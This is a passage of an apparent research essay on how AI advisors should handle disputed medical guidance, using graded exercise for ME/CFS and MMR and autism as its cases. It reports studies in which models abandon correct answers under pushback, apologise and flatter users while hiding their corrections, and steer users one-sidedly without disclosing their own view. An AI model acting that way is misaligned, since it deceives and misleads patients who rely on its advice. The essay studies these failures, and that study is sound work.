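Adding the evidence made Llama's and Gemma's answers worse, and adding a list of research gaps made them worse still, perhaps because the gaps made the user's claim look more reasonable. All four models did best with the text in the last column, but they were still wrong about half the time, even though that text usually describes the experts' confidence in standard terms and so nearly states the answer.

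Some of this may be obedience as much as agreement, since the user also told the model to "rate it accordingly". The effect of the research gaps still matters for medical advice. An honest answer about vaccines mentions what researchers don't know, but unless it also explains how little those gaps change the overall conclusion, both the user and the model may give them too much weight.

One tiny model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54% with or without pressure. Answering "high" every time would also have scored 54%, so it may have ignored the user. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found a similar problem in three small models asked about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. In single exchanges, none of them switched to presenting settled science as an open debate. With a strongly sceptical user, Llama-3.1-8B used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate,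 while Mistral-7B's answers hardly changed. Probes of the models' internal activations detected whether the user was sceptical with 100% accuracy for Llama and the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, but only 72% for Mistral, so Mistral's answers may have stayed the same because the model barely detected the doubt.

Llama was also less steady on vaccines, where its rebuttals of myths became slightly less assertive when the user was sceptical. Cheon measured this by counting phrases, and a coarser rating of the same answers showed almost no change, so the difference may have been too small for a reader to notice. Llama's behaviour on climate could be more dangerous in other cases. If a model asserts the consensus more strongly whenever a user doubts it, a patient who questioned GET in 2015 would have got a firmer recommendation to exercise.

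### Apologising without changing the advice

Larger models keep their answers more often than these results might suggest. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, but they apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and the model kept its claim in 59% of those.

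A patient could easily misread such a reply. If she writes that the programme is hurting her, and the model says it is sorry and that she is right to raise this, she may not notice that the plan below still adds two minutes a week. Affirming phrases can also hide a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models in several languages surround their disagreement with false statements with such phrases. A father who reads that his concern about vaccines is understandable may stop reading before he learns that they don't cause autism.

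In Alnasser and colleagues' study, the challenge most like a report of harm was "That advice could cause real harm." In response, GPT-5.2 kept its advice 24.5 percentage points less often than its own average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its advice 19.9 points more often than its own average. On average, models kept their advice more often when told it was baseless and less often when told they weren't qualified to give it. None of these three challenges contains any information about whether the advice is right.

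In health advice, 57% of replies deferred to someone else, often by suggesting a doctor. Suggesting a doctor is usually sensible, but it doesn't resolve a dispute in which many doctors learned the older advice.

### Revising for a reason

A model that changes its answer isn't necessarily being sycophantic, because the first answer may have been wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures both the share of right answers that a model abandons after pushback (k) and the share of wrong answers that it corrects (c). If a is the share of first answers that were right, then:

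accuracy after pushback = a × (1 − k) + (1 − a) × c

Pushback raises a model's accuracy when its starting accuracy is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, so that the threshold is 75%. Pushback would then raise its accuracy from 60% to 66% on one subject, but lower it from 96% to about 88% on another.

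The effect of pushback also depended on how long the reply could be. When the Qwen models in the study were limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), pushback left their accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. When they had 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points, apparently because they had room to work through the question again and find some of their own mistakes. Attempts to steer the models' internal numbers didn't reduce sycophancy selectively, so training a model simply to resist users could also stop it from correcting errors.

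To study why models revise their answers, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote 198 conversations in which a user made a contestable claim and then insisted on it without adding evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of them. Human coders judged that 18% of its revisions rested on a real argument and 49% were plain capitulation, with the rest in between. In a set of 100 conversations, GPT-4o moved towards the user 81% of the time, and only 11% of its revisions rested on an argument. These figures combine user claims that were broadly correct, contested and broadly wrong, so some of the movement may have been towards the truth. Both models performed best on factual questions.

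### Two users who reject the official advice

In one hypothetical case, a patient in England in 2015 asks a chatbot about her ME/CFS, and it recommends graded exercise therapy (GET), as NICE then did. She replies that she has tried it, and that each time she walked further she collapsed a day or two later. In another, a father asks whether his younger child should have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and the chatbot recommends it. He replies that vaccines cause autism, because his older son stopped talking a few weeks after the injection.

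Both users sincerely describe something they saw, contradict the official advice, and can find websites and a few doctors who agree with them. A model that always defends the official advice will tell the patient to continue a programme that may be making her worse, but if it always gives in to the user, the father will leave his child unprotected against measles. The model can't tell the cases apart by how confident each user sounds, because the father may well sound surer than the patient.

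To tell them apart, a model would first need to separate what each user saw from what each user concludes. It has no reason to doubt that the patient collapsed or that the boy stopped talking. The patient can decide what to do next without settling whether GET harms people in general. Even the RACGP, which recommends graded exercise, treats a severe or lasting rise in symptoms as a sign of too much activity, so a model could tell her to stop increasing her walks and see her doctor without taking a side in the dispute. The father's decision about his younger child, however, depends on a general claim about what vaccines cause.

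The model would then need to know whether the existing research could have detected what the user describes. The GET trials could easily have missed relapses like hers, partly because they defined serious harm strictly. For the MMR vaccine, researchers in several countries have compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated. Those studies would very probably have found a substantial effect if there were one.

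The model would also need to consider how often people would report the same thing if the official advice were right. Signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive the MMR vaccine, so some parents will see one follow the other by coincidence. A delayed collapse after each increase in walking is harder to explain as coincidence, because it happened several times and fits the known pattern of PEM. The model therefore needs to understand how studies work, an understanding that was patchy in the first half of these experiments, and to apply it while a distressed or angry person is disagreeing with it.

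### The missing experiment

The existing experiments test these skills separately. Igoe and colleagues gave models real evidence but no user who disagreed. The users in Koneru and colleagues' study disagreed but were always wrong, and Cheon's sceptics all rejected settled science. Alnasser and colleagues used the same stock challenges whatever the model had answered. About 96% of the first answers to their factual questions were correct, so a model that ignored every objection would have kept almost all of those answers right. *Room to Reconsider* gives credit for corrections, but it mainly compares short replies with long ones, not good objections with bad ones.

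A better experiment would pair the objections. For each piece of medical advice, researchers would write one objection that identifies a real weakness and one that doesn't, with the same length and tone. They would ask the model how confident it was in the advice before and after each objection, and score it like this:

score = average fall in confidence after sound objections − average fall after unsound ones

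A model that never changes its estimate scores zero, and so does one that drops 30 points whatever the user writes. A model that falls from 80% to 50% after a sound objection and from 80% to 75% after an unsound one scores 25. The advice should include some recommendations that guideline bodies later withdrew and some that have held up, so that a model can't do well by treating all official advice alike.

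Researchers would still have to decide which objections count as sound. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a strict scorer might accept only peer-reviewed evidence as a reason to revise, while a permissive one would also accept lived experience. Under the strict standard, the patient's account of her collapses would count as mere pressure, and a model would lose marks if it stopped urging her to walk further.

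## Should an AI advisor defer to experts, judge for itself or report the disagreement?

An AI advisor should normally follow expert consensus, because it would be wrong more often if it overruled the experts whenever it found a flaw in their evidence. But a serious flaw should lower the confidence the advisor expresses, and if a treatment could do lasting harm, lower confidence may be reason enough not to recommend it. Where official bodies disagree, as they do about graded exercise therapy, the advisor should report the disagreement and still suggest what the person asking might do.

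### Following the guideline

An advisor that defers gives the guideline's answer without weighing the evidence. Suppose an advisor handles 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If it defers on all of them, it makes 100 errors. If it instead reviews each one, and rejects 60% of the wrong ones but also 20% of the sound ones, it corrects 60 errors and adds 180, which leaves 220. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, overruling the experts reduces errors only if the advisor rejects wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate it rejects sound ones. In this example, it would have to reject fewer than 60 of the 900 sound recommendations.

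A guideline's errors are also easier to trace and correct than a chatbot's. A guideline has a date, a published evidence review and a committee that critics can challenge. When NICE changed its advice on GET, anyone could read what had changed and why. A chatbot's own verdict may vary with the wording of the question, and a patient has nobody to appeal to. Deferring to experts also works well when the dissenters are mistaken. The father who thinks vaccines cause autism gets the right answer even if the chatbot can't assess his argument.

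An advisor that defers to experts repeats every official error until officials correct it, which in the case of GET may have meant 14 years of harmful advice. Deferring also doesn't work when the authorities disagree. NICE and the RACGP disagree about GET, so a patient in a country without its own guideline can't follow both.

Defenders of deference can reply that NICE eventually changed its guideline, after patients and researchers gave it their evidence. A chatbot that quietly gave patients different advice would not have changed the guideline, and doctors would have kept following it. Defenders can add that deferring doesn't mean ignoring the patient, since even guidance in favour of GET tells people to cut back after a severe relapse. But that doesn't help someone who is deciding whether to start GET.

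### Should an expert's view replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what deference involves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's view gives us a "preemptive" reason, which replaces our other reasons instead of being weighed against them. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light even when she knows she is in a hurry, without weighing the hurry against the law. Zagzebski thinks we should treat someone's beliefs this way if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by adopting them than by working the matter out ourselves.

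The main argument for deferring to experts comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Lackey (2018) quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose you make more mistakes than an authority on some range of questions, and you form your own opinion first and then give the authority's opinion extra weight. You will make mistakes at the authority's rate when you end up agreeing with it but at your own higher rate when you still disagree, so you can match its record only by following it every time.

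Zagzebski supports this with studies of a guessing game. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on 75% of their turns, so they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

Lackey objects that total deference leaves people unable to reject an authority's claim even when it is outrageous. If a churchgoer regards a pastor as a moral authority and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, total deference would require the churchgoer to set aside all the evidence to the contrary. Similarly, if a misprint in a medical guideline multiplied a dose by ten, an advisor that deferred totally to the guideline would recommend that dose.

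Lackey also objects that members of a closed community, such as a cult, can conscientiously judge its teachings reliable because the community taught them how to judge. Language models may have a similar problem. A model will tend to rate medical journals as credible if it learned what counts as a credible source mainly from them, and the same is true of patient forums.

Zagzebski (2017) accepts in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a reply to critics, that people can resolve a conflict between their beliefs in more than one way. The critics give the example of a father who can't accept that his son has died in a war. He could restore harmony among his beliefs by giving up every one that conflicts with his son being alive. Zagzebski answers that the task is to find the most conscientious resolution, which is sometimes obvious and sometimes not. Defenders of GET faced a similar choice, because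 they could keep their theory intact by treating each report of harm as a sign that the patient feared activity.

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's view replaces our own reasons for belief. We criticise laypeople who refuse to defer to scientists, and we can't consistently tell someone both to take an expert's word and to weigh all the evidence first. Trust similarly involves not checking, so parents who use hidden cameras to watch a babysitter don't really trust the babysitter.

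But Keren thinks Zagzebski overlooks a difference between authority over action and authority over belief. A law requiring everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a good reason to do so, even if there was none before. An expert can't create a good reason to believe something in this way, and can only pass on good reasons that already exist. If there are none, the expert's word is misleading. A guideline may have both kinds of authority. If NICE tells clinics not to offer GET, that changes what patients in England can expect from a clinic. But when NICE recommended GET as effective, its claim could be no better supported than the trials behind it.

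Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisors rather than authorities. This helps when experts disagree, because people who have set aside all their own reasons have no basis for choosing between two experts. Lackey's earlier paper, *To preempt or not to preempt*, concludes that no general policy is right, whether we always add an authority's reasons to our own or always replace ours with them.

Each side of the dispute is partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that experts are right about 90% of treatments and an advisor, judging independently, is right about 70%. They disagree when the experts are right and the advisor is wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The experts are therefore right in 79% of disagreements (0.27 ÷ 0.34), compared with 95% of the cases where the advisor agrees with them.

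Raz is correct that the advisor should side with the experts in every case, since they are about four times as likely to be right even when it disagrees with them. But an advisor that defers completely will be 90% confident in every recommendation, when it should be 95% confident if its own assessment matches the experts' and 79% confident if it doesn't. The 95% and 79% figures assume that the advisor makes its mistakes independently of the experts. If it learned its views from their papers, its agreement with them should add less confidence.

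### Checking the evidence independently

If everyone deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. The reanalysis of the PACE trial depended on a patient who refused to accept the published recovery rates without checking them. An AI advisor could do similar checks much more often. A patient who asks about a treatment would presumably want to know if the advisor had found a serious problem.

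The main danger in letting an AI advisor overrule experts is that it will reject sound advice. Even the best current models match expert reviewers' conclusions only about 60% of the time, and some models abandon correct answers when a user objects. An advisor that overruled a guideline whenever it found a flaw would often side with mistaken dissenters.

Supporters of independent judgement can answer that an advisor should judge for itself only where its judgement is reliable. Raz's argument applies only to questions on which the authority makes fewer mistakes than the advisor would. Guideline panels know far more than a chatbot about treating patients, but a chatbot may be better at noticing that a threshold changed if the panel never looked at the protocol. The case for independent judgement will grow stronger as models improve.

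An advisor that had correctly identified the flaws in PACE could justifiably tell a patient that the evidence was weaker than the guideline suggested, but it could not conclude that GET didn't work, because more patients still improved with GET by the measures in the trial's protocol.

Developers can also separate looking for errors from acting on them. A model that finds a discrepancy in a trial can help a researcher write it up, so that other experts can check it and the guideline body can respond. Meanwhile, the model can give patients the official recommendation and tell them about the weakness it found. This answers the complaint that a dissenting chatbot would bypass the people who write guidelines.

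### Laying out both sides

An advisor that reports the disagreement respects the patient's right to choose. The decision to risk a relapse for a chance of improvement depends partly on the patient's job, family and tolerance for risk, which a chatbot rarely knows. Reporting the disagreement also avoids presenting one official body's view as the consensus.

The advisor has to report the disagreement in each conversation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a model can seem balanced overall while giving every user a one-sided answer. If it praises GET to users who like GET and criticises it to users who don't, its answers as a whole will cover both views, but each user will hear only the view they already hold. Their paper is mainly about disputes over values, but the point applies equally to medical evidence.

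An advisor that reports every disagreement may create false balance. It would be true but misleading to say that most scientists think vaccines don't cause autism and some people disagree. The policy can also leave a sick person without advice. Mental effort can bring on post-exertional malaise, so reading a long comparison of trials could make a patient worse. The patient would then have to settle a question that professional committees haven't been able to agree on.

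Defenders of reporting the disagreement reply that the advisor can give each side the space it deserves and then say which option looks better for the person asking. This is a good reply, but it means reporting is no longer a separate policy. To decide how much space each side deserves, the advisor must either count its experts, which is a form of deference, or assess their evidence, which is a form of independent judgement.

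### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The two developers' published rules combine all three policies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. The document calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

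The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), has no matching statement in its rules on objectivity. On factual questions, it tells models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, using reliable sources. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but the notes mention no change to the rules compared here.

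| Situation | Askell and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The official position looks doubtful | Express the uncertainty that the evidence justifies | Emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support |
| Experts disagree | Offer balanced perspectives where relevant, without being evasive | Give significant views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence |
| The user disagrees | Be honest, even if the user won't like the answer | Don't change a factual answer just to agree |
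| The user wants medical advice | Speak frankly, like a friend who has a doctor's knowledge | Give information but leave definitive advice to professionals |

Both sets of rules lead to a plain answer on vaccines and autism. OpenAI tells models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. GET is harder because OpenAI's rule considers both how widely a view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, and these can conflict. In 2015, official bodies widely accepted GET, but the evidence for it depended on unblinded trials with self-rated outcomes. A model could follow the rule either by presenting GET mainly as standard treatment or by giving its critics almost equal space.

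Anthropic's rule is clearer about what should happen when official advice conflicts with the evidence, but it relies more on the model's judgement. A model that wrongly identifies a flaw could follow the rule and still mislead a patient. Askell and colleagues partly address this risk in the same document. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but favour rules where errors would be very serious or individual judgement may not be robust enough. Both conditions may apply when a chatbot might contradict a medical guideline. A sensible rule would require the model always to tell the user what the current guideline recommends, even when it expresses doubts about it.

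In practice, the two approaches differ most in how they handle advice. OpenAI's approach reduces the risk that a patient will treat a chatbot's opinion as a prescription, but the patient's doctor may have learned the older advice. OpenAI's rule is a default that the developer of a medical app can override. Anthropic's approach is more useful to a patient who can't get a specialist appointment, but it does more damage when the model is wrong. Askell and colleagues accept this trade-off, writing that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

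Both developers also want models to express doubts openly. OpenAI tells models to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. It lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override a model's default commitment to truth and objectivity, so a patient's visible irritation should not change what the model says about the evidence.

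These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the ideals in its document.

### How much harm would cancel the benefit?

An advisor can think that a treatment is probably safe and still have good reason not to recommend it. Let b be the extra share of patients who improve with the treatment, compared with specialist care alone, and h the extra share who have a lasting relapse. Let B be the value of an improvement and H the badness of a relapse. The expected benefit per patient is b × B and the expected harm is h × H. The treatment is worth recommending only if:

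b × B > h × H

If k is the number of times worse a relapse is than an improvement is good (H ÷ B), this becomes:

h < b ÷ k

By PACE's own protocol, 11 percentage points more patients improved with GET than with specialist care alone. If a lasting relapse is five times as bad as an improvement is good, the harm cancels out this benefit once GET causes lasting relapses in an additional 2.2% of patients (11 ÷ 5).

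The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change. This table gives the rate of extra relapses that would cancel the benefit:

| Extra patients who improve | Relapse twice as bad | Five times as bad | Ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (PACE's published measure) | 8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 11% (PACE's protocol) | 5.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 5.5% (if half the protocol's gain is bias) | 2.75% | 1.1% | 0.55% |

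The top row makes GET look better than it should. The published measure counted smaller improvements, so a relapse would be worse relative to an improvement, and a column further to the right would apply.

How long each outcome lasts also affects k. In PACE, the groups no longer differed significantly after two and a half years. If GET brings an improvement forward by two years and a relapse of similar size lasts ten years, k is 5. If the relapse were also twice as large as the improvement, k would be 10.

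PACE was too small to show which side of the limit GET is on. The share of patients with a serious adverse event was about 4 percentage points higher with GET than with specialist care alone (95% confidence interval roughly -1.5 to 9). The width of that interval shows how imprecisely the trial measured uncommon harms, although serious adverse events aren't the same as lasting relapses. If 5% of patients would have a lasting relapse without GET, a trial would need about 1,850 people in each group, more than ten times as many as PACE had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7.2%.

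Because nobody knows the relapse rate, the advisor must use an expected rate. Suppose experts call GET safe, and that if they are wrong, it causes lasting relapses in 15% of patients. An advisor that defers completely puts the chance that they are wrong at 10%, as in the earlier example, and expects extra relapses in 0.10 × 15% = 1.5% of patients. That is below 2.2%, so it recommends GET. An advisor that has found reasons to disagree puts the chance at 21% and expects extra relapses in about 3.1% of patients, so it doesn't recommend GET. Both think GET is probably safe, but only the second has used everything it knows. The calculation keeps the benefit at 11 points, although doubts about the trials should lower that too.

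The average rate also matters less once the advisor knows something about the person asking. A patient who collapsed each of the last three times she increased her walking probably faces a risk much higher than 2.2% if she increases it again. Someone who is tired and unfit but has no post-exertional malaise may face a lower risk. The patient should also choose k, because a person who lives alone may fear becoming housebound more than someone whose family can look after them.

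A dissenter could abuse this rule by imagining a harm terrible enough to outweigh the benefit, so the probabilities must come from evidence. Suppose a parent fears that a long-established vaccine causes brain damage. If large studies leave a 1 in 1,000 chance that the effect exists, and would have detected it if it struck more than 1 child in 10,000, the expected risk is at most 1 in 10 million. If 1 unvaccinated child in 100 catches the disease and 1 in 1,000 of those dies, the vaccine prevents one death per 100,000 children. This benefit is at least 100 times as likely as the feared harm, so the advisor should recommend the vaccine even if it can't prove that the risk is zero.

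The same calculation would have counted against taking antiviral drugs for XMRV. Once other laboratories failed to find the virus in patients, the drugs had an expected benefit close to zero but still had side effects. The rule therefore counts against unproven treatments that dissenters promote as well as doubtful ones that officials recommend.

### One answer for millions of people

Suppose a million patients each consult a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of giving bad advice. About 100,000 patients will get bad advice, almost certainly give or take no more than 1,000. If they all get the same advice from one chatbot, which also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number is still 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that all million get bad advice and a 90% chance that none do. A second opinion from the same chatbot won't help, and fewer patients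 will be following different advice, so there will be fewer results to compare that could reveal the mistake.

Doctors don't make their mistakes independently either. In the audit of UK hospital doctors, support for GET was nearly unanimous. A chatbot that deferred to NICE before the 2021 guideline would mostly have repeated an error that patients were already hearing from their doctors. One that judges for itself could spread a new error that no committee has reviewed. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a widely used model to contradict a guideline than for one doctor to do so.

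Scale also helps, because a developer that discovers an error can correct the advice for every user at once, while thousands of doctors have to learn of a change separately. But the developer has to discover the error first, and a patient who gets worse after following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. Even if the patient does, the information may not reach anyone who can act on it.

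A chatbot with many users can do widespread harm by staying silent as well as by giving bad advice. If 100,000 patients follow a recommendation, an error of one percentage point in the relapse rate means 1,000 more or fewer relapses. If graded exercise therapy (GET) works and the chatbot warns everyone off it, thousands of people miss an improvement. The more users a chatbot has, the more it is worth spending to check its answers before release, whether they recommend GET or advise against it.

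Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 people who send the same message, and choosing the best response for the whole group. If 1,000 people ask whether they should exercise more because they are always tired, some will have ME/CFS and many won't. Advice to build up steadily could harm those who have it, and advice to rest could harm the others, so it would be better to ask first whether they get worse a day or two after exertion. OpenAI similarly tells models to weigh the inconvenience of asking a question against the consequences of a wrong assumption, and this question causes almost no inconvenience.

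A model used by millions can also push many people towards the same opinion. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested this with six models and 220 questions that have no correct answer. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI, but not medicine. The researchers first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through.

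Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had picked. Averaging the scores for users who leaned towards that side and users who leaned the other way separates the model's influence from the user's. For example, if the model's replies score +3 with the first kind of user and −1 with the second, the model's own influence is +1.

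When users leaned against the side the model had picked, 46% of replies criticised their position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when they leaned towards it. Of all the critical replies, 85% didn't disclose that the model had a view of its own. On public policy, three models mostly took the user's side, Grok 4.6 argued for its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. Yet all six could argue for either side when asked to, with almost no trace of their own view. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the differences between the models come from training, not ability. They used only one English template for each type of request, so other wordings might give different results.

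Whether GET causes relapses is a factual question, but how bad a relapse is compared with an improvement is a value judgement. If GET caused extra relapses in 3% of patients, a model that treated a relapse as twice as bad as an improvement is good could recommend it, while a model that treated it as five times as bad could advise against it. Two patients could get opposite advice based on the same trial results and never learn that the difference came from a value judgement made during training. Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position is shaping their advice, though they cite research suggesting that disclosure won't remove the influence. The model could also ask the patient how bad a lasting relapse would be for them and base its suggestion on the answer.

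## What should an AI advisor have said in 2012, 2018, 2022 and 2026?

In 2012, a good AI advisor would have passed on the official recommendation of graded exercise, explained why critics doubted it, and told the patient when to stop. It would not have needed to predict that NICE would change its advice nine years later. By 2018, the evidence justified telling patients who crash after activity not to start a programme of fixed increases in exercise, and from late 2021 the official advice in England was the same. This approach does fairly well on four other medical disputes, although it would not have caught the mistaken advice about peanuts. Developers could test models on many such cases by limiting the evidence to what was available at a past date. The main obstacle is that the training data of today's models includes how the old disputes ended, and instructing the models to ignore this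 doesn't work.

### What anyone could have known

An adult in England with mild or moderate ME/CFS asks, "I have ME/CFS; should I follow a graded exercise programme?" Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| End of | Official advice in England | Known weaknesses of the evidence | Reports of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | NICE recommends GET | Patients knew their treatment and rated themselves; PACE had changed its measures of success | Patient surveys from 2000 onwards; serious adverse events in 8% of PACE patients with GET and 4% with specialist care alone |
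| 2018 | The same, but NICE is writing a new guideline | By its original measure, PACE's improvement rate was about a third of the published one; the groups no longer clearly differed after two and a half years | A large survey in which 74% said they got worse |
| 2022 | NICE tells clinicians not to offer GET | NICE rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low | The Forward-ME survey and the interviews that NICE reviewed |
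| 2026 | The same | Researchers have disputed NICE's ratings in print | Still no reliable rate of harm |

Wilshire and colleagues date each PACE publication, which helps to keep later knowledge out of the earlier answers. In 2012, anyone who compared the 2007 protocol with the 2011 paper could see that the measures had changed, but nobody outside the trial could see how much difference this made, because the team did not post the results by the original measure until 2016. The loose definition of recovery did not appear until 2013. Of the trial's four objective measures, the 2011 paper reported only the walking test, which favoured GET.

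### The answer in 2012

> The national guideline recommends graded exercise for mild or moderate ME/CFS, and the largest trial found that it helped moderately. But patients in that trial knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own progress, and the researchers changed how they measured success. Many patients say graded exercise made them worse. Nobody knows how often that happens. If you ever crash a day or two after doing more than usual, I suggest talking to a specialist before you agree to a programme. You can also say no. If you do try one, I suggest starting at a level you can manage on a bad day, and stopping and seeing your doctor if you get much worse or don't settle within a few days.

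The answer opens with the guideline because the patient's doctor will probably follow it. It mentions the reports of harm without a percentage, since surveys of volunteers couldn't provide a reliable one. It leaves out PACE's serious adverse events because chance could easily have produced the difference in the number of patients affected.

The instruction about when to stop is useful whichever side is right. It lets a patient whom exercise harms stop early, and a patient who is merely unfit misses only a few days of exercise.

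An advisor in 2012 also had some reason to distrust dissenters, because *Science* had retracted the XMRV paper a year before. Starting from a reversal rate of one in ten and counting one strong warning sign, it would have put the chance of a reversal at 25% and expected the guideline to stand. That estimate was reasonable even though the guideline was later overturned, since one in four recommendations with a 25% chance of reversal should be expected to be overturned. The advisor would still have given good advice to a patient who crashed, because its advice to stop didn't depend on the forecast.

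### The answer in 2018

> The national guideline still recommends graded exercise, but NICE is rewriting it. By the largest trial's original measure, about 20 in 100 patients improved with it and 10 in 100 without it. After two and a half years there was no clear difference between the groups. In one survey, 74% of people who had tried it said they got worse, though people with bad experiences are more likely to answer. If you crash a day or two after activity, I'd advise against starting a programme with fixed increases, because the possible harm probably outweighs a modest benefit. I'd suggest asking for help with pacing yourself instead. If you are already on a programme and getting worse, I'd advise stopping and seeing your doctor.

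For patients who crash, this answer goes against a guideline that was still in force. The release of the PACE data justifies the change. Extra lasting relapses in about 2% of patients could cancel the smaller benefit, and no trial was large enough to rule out relapses at that rate.

GETSET's favourable result in 2017 also came from self-ratings, so it doesn't change this. The answer is firm only for people who crash after activity. For someone who never does, the advisor should say that the arguments for and against exercise therapy are much more evenly balanced.

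### The answer in 2022

> No. Since October 2021, NICE has told clinicians not to offer programmes with fixed increases in activity. It found the evidence of benefit weak, and many patients had reported harm. Some specialists still think graded exercise helps, and nobody has proved that it never does. For now, I suggest keeping to an amount of activity that doesn't set off your symptoms. If you want to do more, you could ask your GP about an ME/CFS specialist team, whose physiotherapist can plan a programme that lets you reduce your activity as well as increase it. I'd cut back as soon as your symptoms rise, and you should see your doctor if they don't settle within a few days.

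The words "as soon as" come from NICE's distinction between a flare-up and a relapse. A flare-up typically passes in a few days, while a relapse lasts longer and requires a large, sustained cut in activity. NICE warns that the two can look the same at first, so a patient who stays at the new activity level to find out which it is, as GET patients did, may be making a relapse worse.

By 2022, an advisor could also overcorrect. Saying "Exercise is dangerous for people with ME/CFS" goes further than the guideline, which allows exercise with specialist support for patients who want it.

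### The answer in 2026

> In England, NICE tells clinicians not to offer exercise programmes with fixed increases, because the evidence of benefit is weak and many patients have reported harm. Australia's college of GPs still recommends graded exercise, though less strongly than before. A Cochrane review dated December 2024 concludes that exercise probably reduces fatigue, but it includes no trials published after May 2014 and leaves unclear whether serious harm was more common with exercise. I suggest keeping to an amount of activity that doesn't set off your symptoms, and cutting back as soon as they rise. If you want to do more, you could ask about a specialist team. If a setback doesn't settle within a few days, I'd suggest seeing your doctor.

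The answer mentions Cochrane because a patient who searches will probably find its review and may take it for the latest evidence. Cochrane's *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome* summarises eight trials with 1,518 participants. Exercise lowered fatigue by an average of 3.4 points on a 33-point scale by the end of treatment. The evidence on serious reactions came from one comparison of 319 people and is compatible with anything from exercise cutting the risk to one seventh to exercise raising it sevenfold.

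The same summary says that treatment guidelines recommend exercise therapy, which is true in Australia but no longer in England. It also says that people diagnosed by other criteria may respond differently. Those other criteria include NICE's, which require post-exertional malaise.

All four answers are short to spare the patient's energy, and an advisor can offer the details to anyone who asks for them.

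### What the three policies would have produced

| End of | Deference | Independent judgement | Reporting the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yes | Perhaps, with less confidence than the guideline | NICE is in favour, many patients are against |
| 2018 | Yes | No, if you crash after activity | NICE is in favour but reviewing its advice; a reanalysis and the surveys count against GET |
| 2022 | No | No, though some people may benefit | NICE is against; the Australian college and several UK royal colleges are in favour |
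| 2026 | No in England, yes in Australia | The same as in 2022 | The same as in 2022, plus Cochrane's reissued review |

An advisor that deferred to expert consensus would have switched its answer from yes to no in October 2021. One that judged for itself would have switched earlier, once the PACE data were public, but its 2012 answer is the hardest in the table to predict. It might have told patients to refuse GET if it gave most weight to the lack of blinding, or recommended it warmly if it gave most weight to the agreement between trials.

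An advisor could have accurately reported the disagreement in all four years. But if it had added nothing of its own, a patient in 2012 would not have learned what to do after a crash.

### Four disputes with different endings

Anyone who writes a 2012 answer today knows what happened in 2021 and can shape the method to fit. The four answers all use the same method: start from the official advice, lower confidence for serious faults in the evidence, compare the likely benefit with the likely harm, and say when to stop. Applying this method to other disputes, at dates before the deciding evidence was available, gives some protection against hindsight.

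In 2000, British parents were asking whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. The fear came from a 1998 report in *The Lancet* on 12 children, eight of them autistic. As *Vaccine Safety* explains, the report made no proper comparison with unvaccinated children. The journal had not yet retracted the report, so an advisor would have had to judge it by its content. Coincidence could explain the 12 cases, so they were very weak evidence, and measles is dangerous. An advisor using the method would therefore have recommended the vaccine with high confidence.

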